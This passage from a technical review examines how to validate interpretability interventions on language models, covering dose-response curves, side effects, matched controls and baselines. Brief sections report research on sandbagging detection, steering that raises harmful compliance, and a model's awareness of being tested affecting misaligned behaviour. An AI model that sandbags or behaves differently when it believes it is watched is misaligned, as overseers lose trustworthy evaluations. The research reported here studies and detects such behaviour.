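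In another experiment in the same study, the researchers set the late features for one language to zero and added those for another, using activations from a translated prompt. The word in the target language rose substantially in rank, but making it the top prediction usually required changing more features or searching over strengths. A rise in rank is less impressive than a changed answer, but it is better evidence of what the features do at ordinary strength.

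The width of the range of strengths that work can matter a great deal. In the country swaps by Deng and colleagues, doubling the best strength nearly halved the success rate. Researchers could reduce the bias from selecting the best strength by choosing it on one set of prompts and testing it on another, and by publishing the whole dose-response curve.

Researchers can also measure how much the search itself contributes by running the same search on unrelated features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) did this for interventions meant to replace one answer with another. In its "Products" category, the search raised the success rate of random features from 0.5% to 7.6%, compared with 41.7% for the labelled features. Random features did not improve even this much in the other categories. The search's effect is therefore far too small to explain the labelled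 features' success.

### Pathways the model does not normally use

An intervention can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when researchers replace an activation's value along one direction with its value from another prompt.

Suppose that activations differ between Texas and California prompts along a direction $n$, with a value of 1 for Texas and −1 for California, but later layers ignore $n$. Along another direction, $d$, the value is 0 on both kinds of prompt, but later layers would respond strongly if it changed. Now let a researcher intervene on a mixture of the two:

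$$v = \frac{n + d}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The value along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ for Texas and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for California. Replacing the first value with the second means adding $-(n+d)$ to the activation. Only the change along $d$ affects the output, even though the activation along $d$ doesn't differ between Texas and California on natural prompts. The direction $v$ therefore appears to both carry the state and control the answer, but its $n$ component carries the state and its $d$ component controls the answer.

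In a reply published in 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitively good explanations. They attributed the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The reply is a good reason not to reject every intervention that has a dormant component, but some interventions may still succeed for the wrong reason.

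The problem in this example can occur without an unusually large dose, so staying within the natural range does not fully prevent it. For transcoder features, a large dose makes it more likely. Suppose a feature's activation is 4 and a tenth of its decoder direction's length points along a dormant direction. Ablating the feature moves the dormant component by 0.4, while steering it to −5 times its activation moves the component by 2.4. A neuron that starts to respond at 1 would react only to the steering. Transcoders may be less prone to the problem at small doses, because their training does not select directions for their effect on the answer.

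Curved representations cause a related distortion. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that SAE features may correspond to small patches of a curved surface, so that steering with one feature pushes the activation off the surface. If a point starts on a circle of radius 1 and moves 0.2 along the tangent, it ends up 0.02 outside the circle, but if it moves 5, it ends up 4.1 outside. If a model represents numbers along a helix, a small dose of a number feature might shift the number slightly, while a large dose might produce an activation that doesn't represent any number.

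### Self-repair at small doses

Conversely, a small intervention can seem to have no effect because other parts of the network compensate for it. Ameisen and colleagues mention that initially inactive components could dampen a perturbation. Suppose each unit of dose applied to a feature directly lowers the answer's logit by 1, and later layers can restore up to 2. Doses of 1 and 2 then change nothing, a dose of 3 lowers the logit by 1, and a dose of 6 lowers it by 4. A researcher who tried only a dose of 1 would wrongly conclude that the feature did not matter.

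A dormant pathway can produce the same curve as self-repair, with no effect at small doses and a clear effect at large ones. The two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about the feature, but freezing the later components at their values from the clean run can distinguish them. If those components were repairing the damage, the small dose should now have an effect. If they contained the dormant pathway, the effect of the large dose should disappear. In the repeated-name experiments by Kamath and colleagues, freezing the other heads made steering easier, which fits self-repair.

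Needing large doses is only indirect evidence of self-repair. In *MoRFI* (2026), the mean activations of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on different data, differed by 2.03 units in a middle layer. Steering with single SAE features recovered lost knowledge best at strengths that moved activations by 3.89 to 7.78 units, about 1.9 to 3.9 times that difference. The paper attributes this overshoot to the dataset it used to set the scale of the doses. It considers the recovery consistent with later layers correcting the excess, but did not measure that correction directly.

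Recovery can also happen after the model has started to answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used SAE features to steer models away from their task. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B explicitly interrupted itself and returned to the topic while the steering was still active. Smaller models did so less often. The rate is low, but the measured effect can still depend on how much text the researchers let the model write. Most circuit tests measure only the next token, so they would miss this kind of recovery.

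### How far a small-dose prediction holds

Edges in an attribution graph are linear, so their predictions should become less reliable as the dose grows. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured where a similar approximation fails. They studied SAE features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, they used the gradient of the original model's output to predict the effect of steering:

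$$\text{predicted effect} = \varepsilon \, d_j^{T} \, \mathbb{E}[\nabla F]$$

Here $d_j$ is the feature's decoder direction, $\varepsilon$ is the dose, and $\nabla F$ describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the activation. The researchers call this the feature's attribution. It resembles calculating an edge directly, but it goes through the original MLPs and lets attention respond.

| Dose | Agreement between prediction and measured effect |
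| --- | --- |
| A quarter of a standard deviation | Almost exact, with a median ratio of 1.00 in every model |
| The feature's maximum observed activation | Same sign for nearly all features tested |
| Five times that maximum | Off by more than half of the predicted size in most cases |

The agreement at the smallest dose is unsurprising, since a gradient is defined by the effect of tiny changes. The result at the maximum activation is more useful because it suggests linear predictions usually get the direction right for changes as large as those that occur naturally. They become unreliable at five times the maximum. If a feature is already at its maximum, steering it to −5 times that value is a change of six times the maximum, so the size of the effect would be a poor test of a linear graph.

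The gap between predicted and measured effects was much larger when the researchers predicted effects from correlations. They fitted a linear probe to the relation between each feature's direction and the output across natural prompts. For features with the largest probe coefficients, the predicted effect of steering was typically more than 100 times the measured one, even at the smallest dose. The error came from the prediction, not the dose. A feature can be strongly associated with an answer without doing much to cause it. Increasing the dose until the output changes is not evidence that the feature normally plays a causal role.

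### When an orderly curve is not enough

An intervention can fail to control the behaviour well even when its dose-response curve is reassuringly smooth. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, steered small sets of attention heads and other components, without using transcoders. He kept the components and their relative strengths fixed and measured the response at ten overall doses. In one task, he tried to make Qwen3-1.7B refuse requests and scored the effect using the logits of words associated with refusal and compliance.

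In all 48 refusal curves, every increase in dose moved the score further towards its target, giving a perfect rank correlation. Yet at the standard dose, no intervention brought the score close enough to the target to pass Zhang's test. Zhang also applied the opposite intervention to prompts that the model would normally refuse, and it never brought the score close enough to that of the matching harmless prompts. A perfect rank correlation shows only that the effect keeps growing with dose; the effect may still be small, and it may work only from one starting point.

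Zhang steered Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, using directions averaged over a training set. For each of three ways of choosing the components, four of eight curves rose strongly with dose and four fell strongly. Half of the interventions therefore pushed the model steadily further from the correct answer as the dose increased. Averaging the eight curves could make a strong but unreliable intervention look weak.

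The results were better when Zhang calculated a new direction for each test question from a pair of prompts with different correct options. Between four and six of eight curves then rose almost perfectly with dose, depending on how he chose the components. But such a direction contains information about the desired change on that question. The fixed direction is the stricter test of a circuit claim, because a transcoder feature also has the same decoder direction on every prompt.

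### A matched design from health records

*TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to measure a dose-response curve, although it studies a very different kind of transformer, a two-layer model that predicts missing diagnoses in the medical histories of 502,383 people. The researchers trained SAEs on this model and steered selected features to see how its predictions changed.

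They tested 128 patients who had the target diagnosis and 128 who did not. They matched the groups on age, calendar year, length of medical history and the type of diagnosis they masked, and did not use feature activations or model scores to select anyone. For each patient, they hid one diagnosis and added the feature's decoder direction with a strength of

$$\alpha \, q_{75}, \qquad -2 \le \alpha \le 2$$

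where $q_{75}$ is the 75th percentile of the feature's nonzero activations in the training data. A dose of 1 therefore corresponds to a fairly strong but natural activation. The researchers also left the SAE's reconstruction error in place.

Every patient received every dose, so a difference between two points on the curve can't come from a change in the sample. Such changes are a risk when researchers tune the dose separately for each prompt. The matched group shows whether the feature raises the prediction for everyone or only for patients with a relevant history. Antal and colleagues also report uncertainty intervals that account for the pairing.

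A negative dose subtracts a standard amount of the feature's direction rather than simply switching the feature off. If the feature is inactive for a patient, even a dose of −1 creates a state that the SAE could not represent. The positive half of the curve is therefore easier to interpret as a natural change, and ablation has to be measured separately.

The experiment tests a feature's effect on the output, not a chain of features. To test the chain A → B → C in the same way, researchers could choose matched prompts in advance, give each the same doses of A, and measure C and the answer each time. They could then compare the measured slope and saturation point with the values calculated from each prompt's graph.

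## Off-target effects and baseline comparisons

A dose-response curve shows how strongly an intervention affects the measured behaviour, but not what else the intervention changed or whether an unrelated intervention of the same size would have had the same effect. Suppose suppressing a Texas feature makes "Austin" less likely. If it also ruins the model's grammar, or if suppressing any equally active feature has the same effect, the result is weak evidence that the Texas feature has a specific role in producing "Austin".

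### Measuring unintended change

One way to look for unintended change is to apply the intervention to unrelated prompts. Zhang defines an off-target loss on a set of $n$ prompts that does not overlap with the prompts used to test the target behaviour. With KL divergence as the measure of change, it is

$$L_{\text{off}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_j)\,\|\,p'(\cdot \mid x_j)\big)$$

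where $p$ is the original model's prediction for the next token and $p'$ is its prediction during the intervention.

Testing on unrelated prompts works well for steering that adds the same vector on every prompt, but it can be misleading for ablation. A Texas feature is inactive on a soup recipe, so ablating it there has no effect, whatever the feature does elsewhere. A better test uses prompts on which the feature is active but should not matter, such as "Dallas is in Texas, and two plus two is". If ablating the feature changes the answer to the sum, the feature has an effect that its label doesn't describe.

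Researchers can also check for unintended changes in other features by applying the later transcoders' encoders after the intervention and counting the features that changed even though the graph has no path to them. The count should use the unpruned graph, because pruning removes many weak but real paths. Features that were inactive before the intervention need a separate count, since a standard graph provides no prediction for them.

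The third kind of check is for a loss of general ability. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering*, which covers 29 features, steering factors between −5 and 5 did not significantly reduce accuracy for most of the features on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and PubMedQA (medical research). *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found much more damage, so a moderate steering factor is not automatically harmless. Amplifying features that mediate refusal made a model harder to trick into harmful answers, but it also lowered scores on several benchmarks, even for safe questions with no apparent connection to refusal.

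Broad benchmarks can also miss narrow damage. Deng and colleagues noticed the damage from ablating their verb components because they also tested questions about countries.

### Stability and collateral spread

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) asked whether one can tell in advance which features will have side effects. Duan tested 300 SAE features in each of four models, adding one unit of each feature's decoder direction at the last token of many Wikipedia passages. Each feature was strongly active on some passages and inactive on others.

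Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the logits on passage $i$, and $\bar{\Delta}$ the average change over all $n$ passages. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the two:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(\Delta_i, \bar{\Delta})$$

A stability of 1 means steering pushes the logits in the same direction on every passage. A second version takes the absolute value of each cosine, so it does not penalize effects that reverse direction.

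Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably when a feature is steered. Duan used a fixed panel of frequently active features, counted those that changed by more than 0.05, and divided the average count by the average length of the logit change $\Delta_i$. Without this division, a feature could appear to have high collateral spread just because its effect is strong. If steering changes 12 panel features and the logit change has length 4, the collateral per unit of effect is 3.

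Collateral spread differs slightly from off-target effects because it counts every change, including those an attribution graph would predict. A feature with many genuine connections therefore scores badly. To test a circuit, one would first remove the predicted changes from the count.

Duan then predicted both measures from properties available without steering, such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to its neighbours and how strongly it promotes particular tokens. In all four models, these properties predicted side effects better than the feature's frequency or typical activation did. As a stricter test, Duan ranked held-out features by their predicted scores and steered the best and worst groups on new passages. The table uses the absolute version of stability.

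| Model | Stability, predicted clean vs. messy | Collateral per unit of effect, predicted clean vs. messy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 vs. 0.538 | 3.49 vs. 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs. 0.803 | 0.68 vs. 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs. 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 vs. 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 vs. 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 vs. 0.281 |

The predictions worked on both measures only in GPT-2. In Llama they identified features with about 26% less collateral, but in Gemma the reduction was only 4%. No single property seems to identify clean features in general, as the best predictor varied between models. In GPT-2 it was the number of close neighbours, which fits the finding in *Look Before You Steer*. In Llama, a feature's direct effect on the logits predicted collateral best. When Duan switched to a Llama dictionary four times as large, the benefit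 of screening became less consistent and shifted from collateral to stability.

The low stability in Gemma and Llama matters more for circuit research than the differences between groups. Even the supposedly clean features scored only about 0.2, so their effect on a typical passage pointed in a very different direction from their average effect. A steering result on one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on another. Stability would probably have been higher if each feature had been tested only on passages where it was active, which is closer to how researchers test circuits.

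### Retraining the transcoder to reduce side effects

In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the side effects of steering by changing the network being steered. They steered three models towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and checked whether this made them more likely to comply with harmful requests.

They replaced one MLP with a transcoder and retrained it together with a temporary steering vector. Training rewarded the replacement for showing the target behaviour when steered, for responding to harmful requests as the unsteered original did, and for matching the original when not steered. They then froze the transcoder, discarded the temporary vector and fitted new steering vectors by existing methods. The table gives the rate of harmful compliance on three datasets not used in training, for steering vectors fitted only to the target behaviour:

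| Model | Original, unsteered | Original, steered | Replacement, steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.4% | 42.5% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2% | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.9% | 35.0% | 12.9% |

Retraining removed most of the side effect in the Gemma models, and steering stayed about as effective or became more effective. But steering did not produce all of the improvement in the target behaviour. In Gemma-3-12B, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 73.2% in the unsteered original to 84.1% in the steered replacement, but it was already 78.2% in the unsteered replacement.

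Yu and colleagues' method may be useful for controlling a model, but it does not help validate a circuit. They steered the replacement without adding the transcoder's error back, and they trained it to respond to steering differently from the original, whereas a mechanistically faithful replacement would respond as the original does. A graph traced through a transcoder trained this way might show corrigibility and refusal as separate even though the original network entangles them.

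### What each baseline can rule out

Even an intervention with few off-target effects needs to be compared with baselines. Each baseline below keeps part of the intervention and changes the part that is supposed to matter.

| Baseline | Rival explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Random direction of equal length | Any push of this size would have the effect |
| Random active feature | Disturbing any feature in use would have the effect |
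| Feature matched on activation and overall effect on the output | Any equally influential feature would have the effect |
| Untrained or frozen-random dictionary | A large set of arbitrary directions would work as well as learned ones |
| Difference-of-means vector | A simple contrast between prompts would work as well as a dictionary |
| Raw neurons | The network's own units would give an equally small circuit |

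In *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025), steering in a random direction raised the rate of harmful compliance from 0% to 2–27%, depending on the model. Steering with harmless SAE features raised it by only another 2–4%. Without this random baseline, one might have attributed the whole increase to the features.

For most circuit claims, a random direction is an easy baseline to beat. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02, with any given feature. Adding a random vector of length 24 would therefore move the activation by about 0.5 along that feature's direction. A stricter baseline samples random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, so that they tend to lie along directions in which the activations vary.

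Random active features are a more realistic control because the network is already using them. Comparison with them made the boosting result in the Qwen-3 planning tests convincing.

Results were less reassuring in *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging*, a small forum study of a model instructed to perform worse than it could. Steering with some features related to evaluation or sandbagging recovered more of the lost performance than steering with unrelated features. But a feature for Japanese emoticons also recovered performance, for no clear reason. According to the study, steering may just have added noise that disrupted the instruction. One surprising control can be a fluke, so it is better to test many control features and report the full distribution of their effects.

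### Matching the controls

A random active feature may be too weak a control, because researchers tend to choose circuit features with large contributions. If the chosen feature writes a vector of length 10 and the control writes one of length 1, ablating the chosen feature removes ten times as much. Matching the two features on the product of activation and decoder length solves this problem.

Matching controls on output effect is harder. Two features can write vectors of equal length and still differ greatly in how much they affect later layers. But researchers can't match controls on the change in the target answer, because that would remove the difference they want to measure. They can instead match on the overall change in the output, such as the KL divergence on a separate set of prompts, and then compare the changes in the target answer.

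Duan matched groups on predicted effect size in a similar way. In GPT-2, features with good predicted scores were about 0.07 more stable than those with bad ones, but only 0.03 more stable than random controls. Using random controls as the comparison more than halved the apparent benefit. In Pythia, the two groups still differed significantly in their actual effects despite the matching, so researchers should also check the match after the intervention.

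Good controls are especially important when general damage to the model could produce the measured behaviour. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed features that seemed to represent that a test scenario was artificial. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases its rate of misaligned behaviour increased. Random steering can also weaken safety behaviour, so this increase should be measured relative to the increase from suppressing unrelated features equally strongly.

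Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* concludes that recognizing tests influences some of the model's behaviour through an unknown mechanism. In every suppression experiment, the model remained at least about as aligned as earlier Claude models. In a separate analysis without steering, the activations of these features explained only a small fraction of the variation in misaligned actions between trials, so the features alone probably don't determine whether the model behaves well.

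### Dictionaries with random directions

A random-feature control still uses directions from a trained dictionary, so it doesn't test whether training the dictionary matters. To test this, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze parts of SAEs at their random starting values and trained the rest. The resulting dictionaries were almost as interpretable as fully trained ones, and some of their intervention results were surprisingly close too.

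The intervention test edits one fact about an entity and tries to leave the others alone. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The researchers learned which SAE features to copy from another city, such as Tokyo, and averaged two scores, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the rest. These are the results for one SAE architecture in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

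| SAE | Editing score |
| --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder directions kept close to random starting values | 0.73, rising to 0.78 with more active features |
| Encoder frozen at random values | 0.63 |
| Decoder frozen at random values | 0.57–0.62 |

The near-random dictionary did as well as the trained one, which weakens the test as evidence that an SAE has found the right features. But "close to random" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, so the learned component could be up to 0.6 times as long as the direction itself. In the invented Texas example, a cosine of 0.6 with the network's own direction could be enough to change the answer.

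The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner baseline, and it did clearly worse than the trained SAE. The gap is larger than it looks because an intervention that changed nothing should score about 0.5, since it would fail completely on the intended fact and preserve all the others. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder achieved roughly a third to a half of the trained SAE's improvement.

Shi and colleagues add that the editing test was informative only at this layer. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, trained and random dictionaries both scored about 0.5. Shi and colleagues also describe a test of how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence, in which researchers could edit only a limited number of features. The frozen decoder did much worse than trained dictionaries on this test. The limit probably makes the test harder for random directions, because a large enough set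 of them can approximate almost any change.

Another control is to train the dictionary normally, but on a network with random weights. Shi and colleagues describe a study of chess models in which dictionaries reconstructed the board state with a score of 0.85 on a trained model and 0.01 on an untrained one. The test involved no interventions, but it shows that a dictionary's score can depend heavily on what the network has learned, at least when the correct answer is known.

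All these controls used SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues say that their method would also apply to transcoders, but that the gaps may differ in size. For attribution graphs, the random replacement model proposed by Shi and colleagues is still the appropriate comparison.

### A simple average of differences

The difference-of-means vector is the cheapest alternative to a dictionary feature. For Texas and California, it is

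$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{California prompts}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{Texas prompts})$$

where $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer and token. Adding $v$ to a Texas prompt should make the model treat it more like a California prompt.

Simple methods of this kind have often done better than dictionaries in practice. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison in which SAEs were not competitive at steering and detecting concepts with the alternatives, including difference-of-means vectors, prompting and fine-tuning. In another study, ordinary logistic regression detected concepts better on average than probes built on SAE features, even when data were scarce or labels were noisy.

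If the baseline vector $v$ changes "Austin" to "Sacramento" as reliably as swapping transcoder features does, the swap shows that information about the state is present at that layer and affects the answer, but not that the transcoder divided this information into the right units. The circuit claim could still be true, since it does not require a feature to be the best way to steer.

A successful difference-of-means intervention can also support the circuit claim, because the vector is independent of the transcoder and so provides a second way to test whether the Texas step exists. However, the vector contains everything that differs between the two sets of prompts, including the city names and perhaps the answer. Averaging over many cities in each state removes much of the effect of the city names, but not any difference in the answer.

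### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers developed sparse dictionaries largely because they believed that circuits of neurons would be too large and confusing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) presents evidence against this, using Llama 3.1 8B and the subject-verb agreement tasks from *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

They also used that study's two tests, ablating first everything outside a circuit $C$ and then the circuit itself. Ablation here sets units to their average activation, and the score for the first test is

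$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the incorrect verb, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit produces the same logit difference as the whole model.

About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect results on both tests. Arora and colleagues evaluated these circuits in the original model and found them about as small and faithful as those made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, before its last linear step, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also improved the results by using a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution.

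They then traced the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. From 257 neurons with large contributions, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, but steering the "state" group did not. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states.

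The researchers picked the neurons by hand and chose one strength between −4 and 4 for each group, so this case study has some of the same weaknesses as Anthropic's. In a stricter test, they steered a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 similar questions, multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2. This could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

These results undermine the argument that finding a small circuit requires a dictionary, but they don't show that the transcoder's Dallas circuit is wrong. If anything, finding the same steps in another model, with different units, makes those steps more believable. Dictionaries may still be easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark on which SAE features scored higher than neurons for automated interpretability and for detecting concepts from a few units.

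Neurons have another advantage for testing chains. With transcoders, feature B's activation can fall because of a forced direct edge while the original MLP keeps writing the same output. A neuron's activation determines what it writes, so if ablating neuron A lowers neuron B's activation, the original network writes less of B's vector. Where matching neurons exist, repeating an important transcoder test with them would therefore remove one of the test's main weaknesses.

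### When the control moves the answer more

A swap may produce the predicted new answer without carrying over the intended computation. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) demonstrates this. The study tested the states of attention heads, not dictionary features, so its numbers don't directly apply to transcoders, but its controls would work for both.

One test used Qwen2.5-7B and questions about adding or subtracting times. The case for the chosen heads looked strong at first:

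- Ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question.
- A simple classifier could read information about the task from the heads.
- Restoring the leading head's original activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

Quirke then copied this head's state from an addition question into a matching subtraction question. If the head carried the instruction to add, the copied state should make the model more likely to answer with the sum. The log-probability of the sum rose by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely.

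For the control, Quirke copied the state from another subtraction question instead. This state contained no instruction to add, yet it raised the same answer by 1.338, or a factor of about 3.8. Other related answers rose too. The head seems to have carried general information about the context, and the apparent success was not specific to addition.

Another control used a source with the same answer but a different computation, to distinguish transferring a computation from transferring an answer. Quirke steered Qwen along directions that seemed to represent selection from an ordered list, and the model's preference for the intended answer rose steadily with steering strength. But same-answer controls had a comparable effect, and the model's top choice did not change in the hardest cases.

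A control can overturn a claim only if the test could have detected a real effect. Quirke checked this with a vector known to carry a task. In prompts that didn't specify the task, adding the vector raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80%. When the prompt asked for the opposite task, the same vector never succeeded. In a small model trained on addition and subtraction, an intervention changed the computation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random vector of equal length. However, only one of three training runs produced a usable state. So the heads may carry computations that this method could not transfer. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

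The Dallas swap could use both kinds of control. A matched-context control would replace the Texas features with features from a prompt about another Texas city, such as Houston. "Austin" should remain the answer, and "Sacramento" should not become more likely. A same-answer control would use features from a prompt that leads to "Sacramento" without going through California, such as a question about where the Kings play basketball. If those features worked equally well at the same place, the original swap might have carried the city's name rather than the state.

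### An effect of 30 points and a control of 25

To see what a strong control does to a claim, suppose a researcher suppresses a Texas feature on 100 questions about Texas cities. The average probability of "Austin" falls by 30 percentage points, from 80% to 50%. The researcher also suppresses 20 control features, each matched on activation and overall output effect. On average, they lower "Austin" by 25 points, to 55%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

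Suppressing the feature does lower the probability of "Austin" by 30 points, but at most about 5 of those points are evidence that this feature has a special role. This experiment therefore no longer justifies the claim that the Texas feature supplies much of the answer.

Whether even the 5-point difference is real depends on how much the controls' effects vary. If those effects are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 6 points, about one control in five should lower "Austin" by 30 points or more, so the Texas feature would look ordinary. If the standard deviation is 1 point, a 30-point drop would be very unusual for a control, and the Texas feature probably does have a small specific effect.

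The controls could also be too strict. A control feature matched on output effect may itself belong to the circuit, such as one for saying a capital. Suppressing it should then make "Austin" less likely, so subtracting its effect would understate what the Texas feature does. Researchers can reduce this problem by excluding features that the graph connects closely to the answer, as long as they do so before looking at the results.

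A more specific prediction might still save the claim. Without Texas, the model should name other state capitals, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "Dallas". Suppose that 24 of the 30 points lost by "Austin" go to other capitals under the Texas intervention, but only 5 of the 25 do under the controls:

| Change in probability | Texas feature | Matched controls | Difference |
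| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Austin" | −30 | −25 | −5 |
| Other state capitals | +24 | +5 | +19 |
| Everything else | +6 | +20 | −14 |

The size of the drop is still weak evidence about Texas, and where the probability goes is much more informative. The feature seems to influence which capital the model names, while intervening on the controls mostly disrupts the answer. The researcher could fairly claim this if they predicted the effect on other capitals before running the experiment. If they made the prediction afterwards, they would need to test it on a new set of questions.
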